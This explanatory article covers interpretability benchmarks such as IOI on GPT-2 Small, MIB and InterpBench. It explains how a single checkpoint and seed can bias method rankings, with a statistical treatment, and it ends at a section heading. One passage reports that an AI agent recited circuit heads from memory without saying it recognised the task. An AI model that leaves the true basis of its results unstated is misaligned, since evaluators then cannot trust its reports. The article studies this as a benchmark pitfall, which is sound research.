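# Overfitting to one checkpoint and one seed in interpretability benchmarks

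## What an interpretability benchmark measures and what it holds fixed

An interpretability benchmark is a standard test for methods that explain how a trained neural network works inside. It supplies one or more networks, a set of inputs and a scoring rule. Researchers usually test every method on the same network, with the same weights and inputs and often the same random seed. This makes the scores comparable, but a method can also score well because it suits that one network, and the score alone does not show whether it would do well on others.

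### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes from a given input, so they vary between inputs even though the weights are fixed once training ends. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, and the training seed is a number that determines the starting weights, the data order, or both. Changing the seed produces a different checkpoint even when the rest of the training recipe (architecture, data, objective and procedure) stays the same, though the two checkpoints may behave almost identically.

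An interpretability method takes a trained network, the target model, and returns a claim about how it works internally. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) divides the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. Benchmarks are used for the testing, but what they test depends on the choice of parts. That choice is not obvious, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another.

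Much of the literature works with circuits or sparse autoencoders. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained on the first network's activations. Its encoder turns a vector of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from the few that remain. Researchers hope that each entry in the list, called a feature, stands for something a person can name, such as a percent sign after a number.

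### One evaluation from start to finish

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced what has become the most studied circuit in language models in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next word. Success is usually measured by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

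To find the components behind this difference, researchers use activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which requires a second sentence, the counterfactual, that differs from the original in some chosen respect. For example, the counterfactual could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is now "John". The researcher runs the model on the counterfactual and saves its activations, then runs it on the original sentence while replacing the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with the saved value. If the logit difference collapses, the model depends on that head to tell the two sentences apart. If the logit difference doesn't change, either the head is irrelevant or another head can compensate for it. Repeating this for every component gives a ranking,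 and one simple method is to propose the top-ranked components as the circuit.

Testing the proposed circuit turns the procedure round. The original sentence goes in, the circuit's components compute as usual, and counterfactual values replace everything outside the circuit. If the circuit does the work, "Mary" should still come out ahead. The score is faithfulness, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, define as

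f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything outside it patched, and ∅ is the network with every component patched. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the full model scores 3.0, that patching everything brings it to −1.0, so that "John" is now ahead, and that the circuit scores 2.0. Then f = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75. The circuit recovers three quarters of the distance between the empty circuit and the full model. A score of 1 means that it matches the full model's logit difference.

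Wang and colleagues used a different formula. They divided the gap between the circuit and the full model, 0.46, by the full model's 3.56, and reported that their circuit of 26 heads achieves 87% of the model's performance. With the invented numbers, this formula gives 2.0 / 3.0, or 67%, for the circuit that scored 0.75 under the previous one.

The counterfactual also determines what a circuit has to explain, because patching only picks out components that respond to the difference between the two sentences. Swapping the roles of Mary and John shows how the model tracks which of them is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues instead used sentences with three unrelated names, which also removes the repeated name. Neither counterfactual reveals a component that only registers that the next word should be a name.

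Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the published IOI circuit on the same model to see how much such choices matter. Patching individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one variant to a median well above 100%. Using activations from single counterfactual sentences instead of averages over many lowered it. The order of averaging and dividing also mattered. If the full model scores 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3.0 and 1.0, averaging before dividing gives 89%, while dividing before averaging gives 138% because the second prompt alone counts as 200%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first also raised the score in the real data, where a few individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

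### Where chance enters

The choices above are deliberate, and writing them down can settle them. Chance is harder to deal with, and it enters at several points.

Randomness first enters when the target model is trained. The GPT-2 small checkpoint that researchers use is one of many that its training recipe could have produced. Analysing it on a thousand different inputs would not reveal whether the same circuit, or the same ranking of methods, would appear in a model trained from another seed.

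Many interpretability methods add their own randomness, which the method seed controls. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data and changed only the seed for the SAE's starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a close counterpart under the other seed. A benchmark that uses one SAE per model cannot detect this variation. Paulo and Belrose also learned from the team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, that every SAE in it started from the same seed. They think this probably helped an earlier study match features between SAEs on neighbouring layers of those models.

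How much this instability matters depends on what a benchmark scores. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features which reappear across seeds carry most of the signal needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. The unstable features have little effect individually and reflect low-dimensional structure that does recur, but that each SAE divides up differently. A score based on reconstruction would therefore probably vary little between seeds, while a score that depends on finding one particular feature would vary much more. A single seed can also control several things at once. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), it set both the SAE's starting weights and the data samples for training and evaluation. Results were robust across two seeds, but if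 they had differed, nobody could have told whether the weights or the data were responsible.

The sampling of inputs and counterfactuals is another source of variation. A circuit is supposed to describe the model's behaviour on a task in general, but the method uses only a finite set of sentences. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling with replacement, and reran circuit discovery on each. They measured overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, so identical circuits score 1. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections. Running the same pipeline on one fixed dataset returns a single circuit and doesn't reveal this variation.

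*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure for image classifiers that combines 1,000 random deletion masks. Across 40 seeds and 100 image categories, its circuits overlapped by 0.973 on average. Those runs changed the procedure's seed, so the figure is not directly comparable with 0.561, but the result suggests that a method can be designed to avoid instability on this scale.

Finally, scores depend on how the scoring is done. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness rises steadily with the number of counterfactual sentences used to compute the average activations, so a score depends on the size of that sample and, presumably, on which sentences are in it. When a method produces a written explanation, another language model often scores it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus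 4.1 that runs experiments on the components of a known circuit and describes what each one does. GPT-5 then matches each description to one of the explanations in the original human study. The researchers ran the analysis three times per task, grouped the components five times per analysis, and reported substantial variance between runs. Some of that variance must come from the agent, since it also appeared in a second measure that needs no judge. A benchmark that records one verdict on one run cannot measure how much the agent or the judge varies.

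### Why designers fix them anyway

The best reason to hold the sentences and the checkpoint fixed is that it permits paired comparison. If a sentence is hard for every method, its difficulty cancels when we subtract one method's score from another's, so a small real difference can be detected with far fewer trials. The same is true of a checkpoint that is hard to explain. The method-by-checkpoint interaction, which is the part of a score that comes from how well a method suits a particular checkpoint, does not cancel. If the comparison uses only one checkpoint, this interaction remains in the difference between the methods' scores and looks like a general advantage of one method.

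Mueller and colleagues fix which counterfactual goes with each input to keep evaluation consistent. The counterfactual largely defines the task, so two methods that chose their own counterfactuals would be solving different problems.

A frozen checkpoint also lets another laboratory rerun an experiment and compare it with older results. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI on GPT-2 small partly because of the existing literature on its circuits. Results can still differ when the weights are the same. That study reports 79.7% accuracy on the task, Mueller and colleagues report 92%, and Wang and colleagues report the 99.3% given above. The prompts differ, and so does the measure. Wang and colleagues only compare the two names with each other, whereas Mueller and colleagues look at what the model generates.

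Compute is also a constraint. Exact patching of every connection takes a number of model runs proportional to the number of connections times the number of sentences. Méloux and colleagues had enough compute to do this only on GPT-2 small, and Mueller and colleagues left it out for their larger models. Training SAEs also takes a lot of compute. Paulo and Belrose trained theirs for a small model, Pythia 160M, on 8 billion tokens (word pieces) of text. Unsurprisingly, Mueller and colleagues reused two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Training new target models as well would multiply the compute required.

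### Three different faults

A benchmark that uses one checkpoint and one seed can mislead in three ways, which are easy to confuse because each can rank the wrong method first.

A developer overfits to a checkpoint by trying several thresholds, patching rules or approximations and keeping whatever scores best on GPT-2 small, when some of those choices help only on those weights. This can happen without bad faith, and testing on new sentences does not prevent it if the model stays the same. Mueller and colleagues warn about the related danger of hill-climbing on the same few tasks. Haklay and colleagues found an extreme case in which Claude Opus 4.1, asked about the IOI circuit without any experimental results, listed the circuit's heads by layer and number from memory. Such a list could help a lot on GPT-2 small but not on a retrained copy, where there is no reason for the same head to do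 the same job. The agent also relied on experiments, since its accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced most of its experimental results with scrambled ones. But memory could still contribute to a score unnoticed, because Claude never stated during the analysis that it recognised the task.

A checkpoint can be unrepresentative even if nobody has tuned a method to it. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They tentatively blamed dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the network. If they are right, methods that cope well with backups have an advantage on GPT-2 small that they may not have on models trained without dropout. Mueller and colleagues add that such a small model may rely on qualitatively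 different mechanisms from larger ones. In their own IOI results, on a scale where 0 is perfect, exact patching of connections came first on GPT-2 small with 0.02, but scored 0.49 on Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where an approximation that needs less compute scored 0.01. They suspect this reversal was partly due to the small number of examples they could run with the exact method. The two models also differ in far more than their seeds, so the reversal is not evidence about retrained copies of either.

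Suppose one method scores 0.75 and another 0.72, and each score varies by 0.05 between runs. The ranking is then little better than chance, even if the checkpoint is typical and neither method was tuned to it. Méloux and colleagues observe that circuit studies seldom report uncertainty. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

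Rerunning the methods with new seeds and resampled inputs reveals unreported variation, but detecting the other two faults requires other checkpoints, because rerunning doesn't change the weights. If a method scores lower on retrained models, either fault could be responsible. Researchers can distinguish them by checking whether methods that nobody tuned on the original checkpoint drop by the same amount. If they do, the original model was probably just easy to explain. A drop only in the tuned methods suggests overfitting.

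## What current benchmarks fix and what they withhold

Researchers need scores on several checkpoints, ideally including some the method's developers have never seen, to tell whether a method overfits or a model was just easy to explain. Mueller and colleagues note that papers on circuit methods usually test one or two models. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses five. They keep some of its test sentences secret, but none of its language models.

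### The models and tasks in MIB

Four of the five models are language models that anyone can download: GPT-2 Small with 117 million weights, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Mueller and colleagues chose them to cover a range of sizes, families, abilities and prominence in earlier research. The fifth is a very small transformer that they trained to perform the IOI task using a known circuit, so that they could compare a proposed circuit with it.

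MIB's four main tasks deliberately include two that researchers had already studied at length (IOI and two-digit arithmetic) and two that they had studied much less (multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and grade-school science questions). Mueller and colleagues warn that "studying the same tasks can lead to hill-climbing on narrow distributions", which means making small changes and keeping whichever ones raise the score. They add that testing on new models and new tasks could verify that earlier advances were real. MIB offered both when it came out, since few people had analysed Qwen-2.5, but researchers soon become familiar with a model on a public leaderboard.

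Some models can't do some of the tasks. GPT-2 Small answers 6% of the multiple-choice questions and 3% of the science questions correctly, so the circuit results include it only for IOI, the one task on which all four language models have circuit scores. Comparisons between models on the same task therefore rely mostly on the task that researchers know best. No two of the models differ only in their training seed.

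MIB's second track tests methods for locating causal variables. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate quantity, such as the carried digit in an addition, and the method has to find where the model stores it. The evaluator tests this by taking the stored value from one input, inserting it while the model processes another, and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues chose where to look using Wang and colleagues' published analysis of one checkpoint, GPT-2 Small. They ran their baselines only on the attention heads identified in that analysis and left the other three models to future participants.

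### Scoring a method at many circuit sizes

Most circuit methods rank the connections in a model, and the circuit then depends on how many of them the researcher keeps. To avoid choosing one cut-off, Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections up to the whole model. If C_k is the circuit that may use a proportion k of the connections, and f is its faithfulness, the two metrics are

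CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. Both areas are approximated by connecting the faithfulness values at the measured circuit sizes with straight lines.

CPR and CMD treat components that work against the right answer differently. In IOI, some of GPT-2 Small's attention heads lower the score of the correct name. A circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model, with a faithfulness of, say, 1.4. This raises its CPR, but the extra 0.4 counts against its CMD. CPR therefore suits a search for components that help the model succeed, while CMD suits a description of everything the model does on the task, including what hurts its performance.

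A random ranking has a CMD of 0.75 on GPT-2 Small, which matches a simple calculation. If random circuits recover nothing until they contain the whole model, faithfulness is a distance of 1 from its target of 1 for every size up to half the connections, which contributes 0.5. The distance then falls in a straight line to 0, which contributes another 0.25. Very small circuits have little weight in the CMD. As long as faithfulness stays between 0 and 1, all the circuits with under a tenth of the connections can add at most 0.1.

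### What the private test set withholds

Mueller and colleagues divided the sentence templates, names, objects and places for the IOI data into four groups with no overlap, and generated the training, validation, public test and private test sentences from one group each. Participants never see the private sentences. This is sensible because a circuit could include connections that matter only for particular names, and unfamiliar names would expose them. All four sets use the same rule for making counterfactuals, which replaces the second mention of the subject with a third name. If Nick and John go somewhere together and Nick then offers something, the counterfactual has Bob make the offer instead, so neither of the first two names is the correct answer.

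The new names in the private IOI sentences make little difference to the scores. No baseline's CMD changes by more than 0.06 between the public and private sentences on any model, whereas the CMD of exact patching rises by 0.47 between GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5. This suggests that a new set of names is a much easier test than a new model. However, the organisers ran these baselines themselves and had no reason to spend months tuning on the public sentences, so the results don't show how well the private ones would limit overfitting by a team that did.

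Participants in the circuit track run their methods on their own computers. For each model and task, they upload either an importance score for every component or connection, or nine circuits of increasing size. The organisers run these circuits on the private sentences. Each entry in an uploaded file refers to a specific part of a known network, such as head 9 in layer 9, so nobody could prepare the file for a model they had not seen. The organisers also cannot tell how many versions a team tried before uploading one. To test methods on a hidden model, the organisers would need code from participants that they could run themselves. Participants in the causal variable track do submit some code, but it comes with transformations they have already trained on the public models.

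### One method on two models

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One of the methods was Isolating Path Effects (IPE), which Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *IPE*. Most circuit methods score individual connections, but IPE scores complete paths from the input to the output and changes only the messages that travel along the path being scored.

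IPE did very well on GPT-2 Small and badly on Qwen-2.5. The table gives the CMD on IOI for IPE, other entries and baselines. A dash means there is no score.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| IPE | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
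| Attribution patching, integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Edge selection with bootstrapping | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | – |

Arad and colleagues say all their reported scores are from the private sentences, but their baseline scores are the same as those Mueller and colleagues give for the public sentences. The public and private IOI scores are so close that this hardly affects the comparison.

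The drop for IPE is large. If the faithfulness of its circuits stayed between 0 and 1, a CMD of 0.57 means that even the circuit allowed half of Qwen-2.5's connections recovered at most 45% of the distance between the empty circuit and the full model. IPE's CPR on IOI also fell from 2.24 to 0.35, compared with 0.28 for a random ranking on Qwen-2.5. On the multiple-choice task with the same model, its CPR was 0.45, compared with 1.19 for the best entry.

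One might suspect that Qwen-2.5 is simply hard to explain, but other methods did well on it. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a connection without replacing it. It multiplies the change in the sending component's activation by the slope of the logit difference at the receiving component:

estimated effect = (a_u − a′_u) × ∂m/∂a_v

Here a_u is the sender's activation on the original sentence, a′_u is its activation on the counterfactual, and a_v is the receiver's input. This estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes between the two sentences, so the integrated-gradients variants average the slope over several intermediate points, five in these experiments. Both variants have a CMD between 0.01 and 0.04 on all four language models. Faithful circuits for IOI therefore exist in Qwen-2.5, and the poor score comes from combining IPE with that model.

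This is a method-by-checkpoint interaction, but it doesn't prove that anyone tuned IPE to GPT-2 Small. There is some reason to suspect tuning, because Brunello and colleagues checked IPE against the best-known result on that model and report that it recovers the canonical IOI circuit from earlier work. But the two models also differ in size, architecture and training data. Qwen-2.5 has about four times as many weights, and the number of paths through a network grows much faster with depth than the number of connections. A search that covers GPT-2 Small well might miss most of the important paths in a deeper model.

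The measurements on Qwen-2.5 may also have been too weak. Brunello and colleagues found that replacing a path's effect with its counterfactual value worked better than removing the path on GPT-2 Small, as they expected. They found no significant difference on Qwen-2.5 and called for larger experiments. Exact patching, which the organisers ran on fewer examples than the other methods, has almost the same gap between the models.

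A method with almost no settings to tune can also collapse on a new model. Plain attribution patching is a single formula, yet its CPR on IOI is 1.20 on GPT-2 Small and 0.26 on Qwen-2.5, slightly below a random ranking. The formula may have been chosen partly because it worked on familiar models. We can't tell from the scores whether the drop comes from that choice or from differences in size and architecture between the models. Running IPE on new copies of GPT-2 Small trained from other seeds would be more informative, because the size and architecture would stay the same.

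Steady scores across the four models don't rule out tuning either, because participants could see all four and adjust their methods to each. The edge-selection entry in the table recomputes the importance scores on resampled training data and drops connections whose score changes sign. This protects against chance effects of which sentences were chosen, and on IOI its CMD is at most 0.04 on every model. On the multiple-choice task, its CMD is 0.08 on Qwen-2.5 and 0.07 on Gemma-2, but 0.45 on Llama-3.1, compared with 0.14 for attribution patching with integrated gradients on inputs on the same model. The task has only 110 training questions, but all three models share them, so the small sample can't fully explain the higher CMD on Llama-3.1.

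The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of four circuit methods. It had the best CPR on GPT-2 Small and on the multiple-choice task with Qwen-2.5, and tied for best on IOI with Qwen-2.5. Averaging may cancel some of the errors that a single method makes on a particular model, though two models are too few to tell.

In the causal variable track, one team entered two methods that learn non-linear transformations of the activations. On questions about which country a city is in, both reached 70% accuracy on Llama-3.1, compared with 58% for the best baseline. Arad and colleagues caution that a sufficiently flexible transformation can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't contain, and ask for further checks. Such a transformation is fitted to one set of weights by design, so its score on new questions doesn't show whether the same training procedure would succeed on another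 model.

### Models with a known answer

Faithfulness is an indirect measure, because nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 Small or Qwen-2.5. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers with known circuits. For 85 of them, they began by using a tool called Tracr to compile a short program into transformer weights. Compiled weights are mostly zero and very different from those produced by ordinary training, so a method that works on them may fail on a real model.

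They therefore trained a new transformer to reproduce each compiled one step by step, assigning each step of the program to a component of the new network. During training, they replaced a step's value with its value from a second input, in both the compiled model and the assigned component, and penalised any difference between the two models' outputs. They did the same with unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, unassigned components performed part of the computation, so the supposed circuit was wrong.

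When the true circuit is known, AUROC can score a method's ranking of connections. It is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. On 16 of the models, Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, with subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's components. An earlier comparison on a handful of tasks had found no clear difference, but across these 16 models ACDC was clearly better, with a p-value of about 0.0004. On one of the 16, however, ACDC lost to every other method except plain attribution patching, so a benchmark that used only that model would have ranked it near the bottom.

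Adding models to a benchmark doesn't help with a quirk they all share. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because training continued until the models made no errors on the validation data. They think this could explain why subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching, both of which rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC. If so, part of ACDC's advantage comes from the training recipe and might disappear on ordinarily trained models. They also stress that their models are tiny and that each performs only one task.

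InterpBench also has only one model per program. When a method does badly on a model, we can't tell whether the program was hard or that particular set of weights was. Suites of model organisms, in which several models share a planted behaviour, can separate these two explanations. Gupta and colleagues published both the weights and the correct circuits, so nothing in the benchmark is secret.

The 86th model implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues described, and MIB's known-circuit model follows the same design. On MIB's model, exact patching has an AUROC of 0.28, which is worse than a random ranking (0.44), while attribution patching with integrated gradients on activations has 0.81. Exact patching is one of the best methods for IOI on GPT-2 Small, so its rank depends heavily on the model and on how we score the result.

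### The designs side by side

Other benchmarks are narrower. RAVEL tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without disturbing the others, and MIB includes part of RAVEL in its causal variable track. SAEBench compares only sparse autoencoders (SAEs). AxBench compares ways of steering a model's output, and Mueller and colleagues cite its finding that SAEs perform poorly against simple baselines. They similarly found, on different tasks, that SAE features located causal variables no better than the model's ordinary neurons did. The two results together are more persuasive than either alone, although both benchmarks tested models that were already public.

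The table compares the designs described so far with the evaluation of interpretability agents by Haklay and colleagues.

| Evaluation | Held fixed | Varied | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIB, circuits | Weights of each model; the counterfactual for each input | Method, task, model, circuit size | Test inputs |
| MIB, causal variables (including part of RAVEL) | Weights of each model; the hypothesis; pairs of inputs | Method, task, model, layer | Test inputs |
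| InterpBench | Weights and correct circuit of each model | Method; program and model together | Nothing |
| Evaluation of agents | Weights; the components to explain | Task and model together; repeated runs | Human explanations, which are already published |

None of these evaluations withholds a model, and none includes a retrained variant of one.

### When the checkpoint is famous

GPT-2 Small is still a common choice. *IBCircuit* (2026), which introduces a new circuit-finding method, concentrates on GPT-2 because it is a "classical model" for this kind of work. As researchers publish more results on one set of weights, more of those results end up in the training data of the language models that now help with interpretability.

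Haklay and colleagues encountered this problem with their agent, which is given a known circuit and explains its components. The agent could use activation patching, the heads' attention patterns, and a tool that converts intermediate activations into predicted words. The six tasks came from published studies, and three used GPT-2 Small. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component.

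The agent's explanations often agreed with the human ones, but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed batch of experimental results and answered in one go. A score based only on the final explanation therefore didn't reflect the agent's work in designing its own experiments. It also didn't show whether an explanation came from experiments or from memory.

Claude Opus 4.1 gave Haklay and colleagues a list of IOI heads from memory that was correct for four of the published groups and included two wrong heads in a fifth. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit from memory, though less accurately. The simpler system once described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern, the term from the original study. Most of the explanations didn't borrow such terms, and neither system matched the human explanations perfectly, so the researchers could easily have missed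 this memorization without testing for it directly.

Haklay and colleagues also varied how much of the experimental evidence they shuffled. Accuracy hardly changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the evidence. Below that level, the systems were either still detecting the pattern despite the noise or filling the gaps from memory, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

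Another of the six tasks that Haklay and colleagues used was IOI on Pythia-160M, where the published circuit has 14 heads, compared with 18 in GPT-2 Small. Only four head positions appear in both circuits, and only one has the same role in both. Head 8.10, for example, suppresses attention to the repeated name in GPT-2 Small but copies the correct name to the output in Pythia-160M. An agent that recited the GPT-2 Small circuit would get nearly all of the Pythia heads wrong. The two models also have different training recipes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

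Even on a model with no published circuit, an agent could make a good guess about the general mechanism. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about a task in which a model has to track which object is in which box. Claude said it didn't recognise the circuit, yet it often described an algorithm close to the published one. New weights would make remembered head numbers useless, but they wouldn't prevent this kind of guess. To exclude guessing, an evaluation would also need behaviours whose mechanism isn't obvious from the task.

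Haklay and colleagues also tried a score that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped every pair of heads in a circuit and checked whether heads the agent had grouped together were more interchangeable than other pairs. For IOI on GPT-2 Small, groupings that did well on this test tended to match the human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.74. On Pythia-160M, the correlation was 0.03. They present the score as a proof of concept, and on this evidence it would need testing on many more models before it could replace human explanations.

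## The statistical case against testing on one checkpoint

Haklay and colleagues' swapping score agreed well with human explanations on GPT-2 Small but hardly at all on Pythia-160M. If they had tested only GPT-2 Small, the score would have looked dependable. We can't tell from one case how often a single checkpoint misleads, or by how much. Simple statistics help answer both questions, but the answers depend on how much a method's score varies between checkpoints, which we can learn only from experiments.

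### How a checkpoint shapes a method

Developers make many choices while running a method on a model, and the model influences each of them. Suppose a method reads activations from a single layer. The developer tries all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, gets the best score from the eighth, and recommends reading from two thirds of the way up. That rule might suit language models in general or only these weights. The layer where a type of head forms can vary even between seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) found that heads attending to the previous token tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4 of the smallest Pythia model, depending on the seed.

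Thresholds can also overfit to one checkpoint. Many circuit methods keep a connection if its estimated effect exceeds a threshold, but the typical size of an effect depends on the model's weights. A threshold that separates important connections from the rest on one checkpoint may keep far too many on another.

The developer also has to choose an ablation type, which determines the value that replaces a disabled component's activation. This is usually zero, an average activation, or the activation from a counterfactual sentence. Brunello and colleagues' evidence for counterfactual values came from GPT-2 Small, so a team that started with Qwen-2.5 might reasonably have chosen differently. For SAEs, developers also choose the dictionary size, or number of features, and the best size for one model's activations may not be best for another's.

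*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that several incompatible explanations often fit a network's computations equally well, and that the dataset, the optimisation procedure and the settings determine which one a method finds. If this is right, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring setting is also choosing between explanations, based on a score from one checkpoint.

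Publication has a similar effect even if nobody tunes anything. An idea that works on GPT-2 Small is more likely to become a paper than one that fails there, and later researchers build on those papers. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes this process for image classifiers, where each published model carries some information about the test set and newer models inherit it. Even a careful developer who reports every threshold they tried can't report the ideas that other people dropped.

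### Why more inputs don't solve the problem

Suppose a benchmark compares methods A and B, and A is slightly better on average over all the checkpoints we care about. On a particular checkpoint s, the measured difference between their scores is

D_s = d + g_s + e_s

Here d is the true average difference. The method-by-checkpoint interaction, g_s, is how much more checkpoint s favours A than the average checkpoint does. It averages zero across checkpoints and has a standard deviation of t. The sampling error, e_s, arises because the benchmark uses a finite number of inputs. Its standard deviation is v/√n, where n is the number of inputs and v is the standard deviation of the difference between the two methods on a single input.

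Now suppose the benchmark uses K checkpoints drawn at random, with n fresh inputs on each, and averages the K differences. The variances of independent errors add, and averaging K independent values divides the variance by K. The variance of the average difference is therefore

t²/K + v²/(Kn)

Increasing n shrinks only the second term. With one checkpoint, the variance can't fall below t² even with infinitely many inputs.

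As an invented example, suppose A is better by d = 0.01, the interaction has a standard deviation of t = 0.03, and v = 0.5. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability that B wins is Φ(−d/σ), where σ is the square root of the variance above and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Checkpoints | Inputs on each | Standard deviation of the measured difference | Probability that the worse method wins |
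|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.030 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.18 |

Increasing the inputs from 1,000 to 100,000 on the same checkpoint reduces the chance of a wrong ranking by only about one percentage point. Spreading the original 1,000 inputs over ten checkpoints reduces it by nine points, but requires nine more models. With 1,000 inputs on each checkpoint, the chance of a wrong ranking is still more than one in six with ten checkpoints, and it takes 32 to bring it below 5%.

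More inputs can even make matters worse, because researchers usually calculate error bars from the inputs alone. In this example, with 1,000 inputs on one checkpoint, the usual 95% confidence interval is the measured difference plus or minus 0.031, and it contains the true average difference, d, about 64% of the time. With 100,000 inputs, the interval narrows to plus or minus 0.003 and contains d only 8% of the time. The probability that the worse method wins by a statistically significant margin rises from 11% to 33%. These intervals are valid for that one checkpoint, since they contain d + g_s 95% of the time, but not for checkpoints in general.

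A benchmark with one checkpoint also can't show how large the problem is. It produces one value of D_s, which depends only on the sum of d and g_s, so no analysis can separate them. With two or more checkpoints, we can compare the spread of D_s with the spread expected from sampling error alone, and the excess estimates t².

The formula slightly underestimates the error when every checkpoint is tested on the same sentences, as in most benchmarks. A sentence that happens to favour A on one checkpoint may favour A on the others too. Part of the sampling error is then common to all the checkpoints, and adding more checkpoints doesn't remove it. This part shrinks with more sentences, so a benchmark needs a reasonable number of both sentences and checkpoints.

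### Picking the best of twenty settings

The previous example assumed that both methods were fixed before the test. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that a developer tries 20 settings of one method and keeps the one with the highest score. All 20 are equally good on average, but each has its own interaction with the checkpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen setting looks about 0.037 better than it is. That is nearly four times the true difference between the methods in the previous example.

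Much of the inflation comes from the first few attempts. The best of five settings looks 0.023 better than it is, and the best of 100 looks 0.050 better. A developer who remembers trying "a handful of things" may therefore have inflated their score nearly half as much as one who ran a large automated search.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival method is truly better by 0.01 and its score has the same interaction, but its developers ran it only once, with default settings. The tuned method still wins about 89% of the time, even with unlimited inputs. Benchmark organisers usually run the baselines themselves. If they tune the baselines less than entrants tune their own methods, the comparison favours the entrants.

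Testing on new sentences doesn't reveal the inflated score, because the chosen setting works 0.037 better on those weights and will do so again on any fair sample of inputs for the same task. On a new checkpoint, the interaction is a fresh draw with a mean of zero, so the advantage disappears on average. If the developer had chosen the setting by its average score over ten checkpoints, the standard deviation would have been 0.02/√10, or 0.006, and the expected exaggeration 0.012.

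### Adaptive reuse of a test

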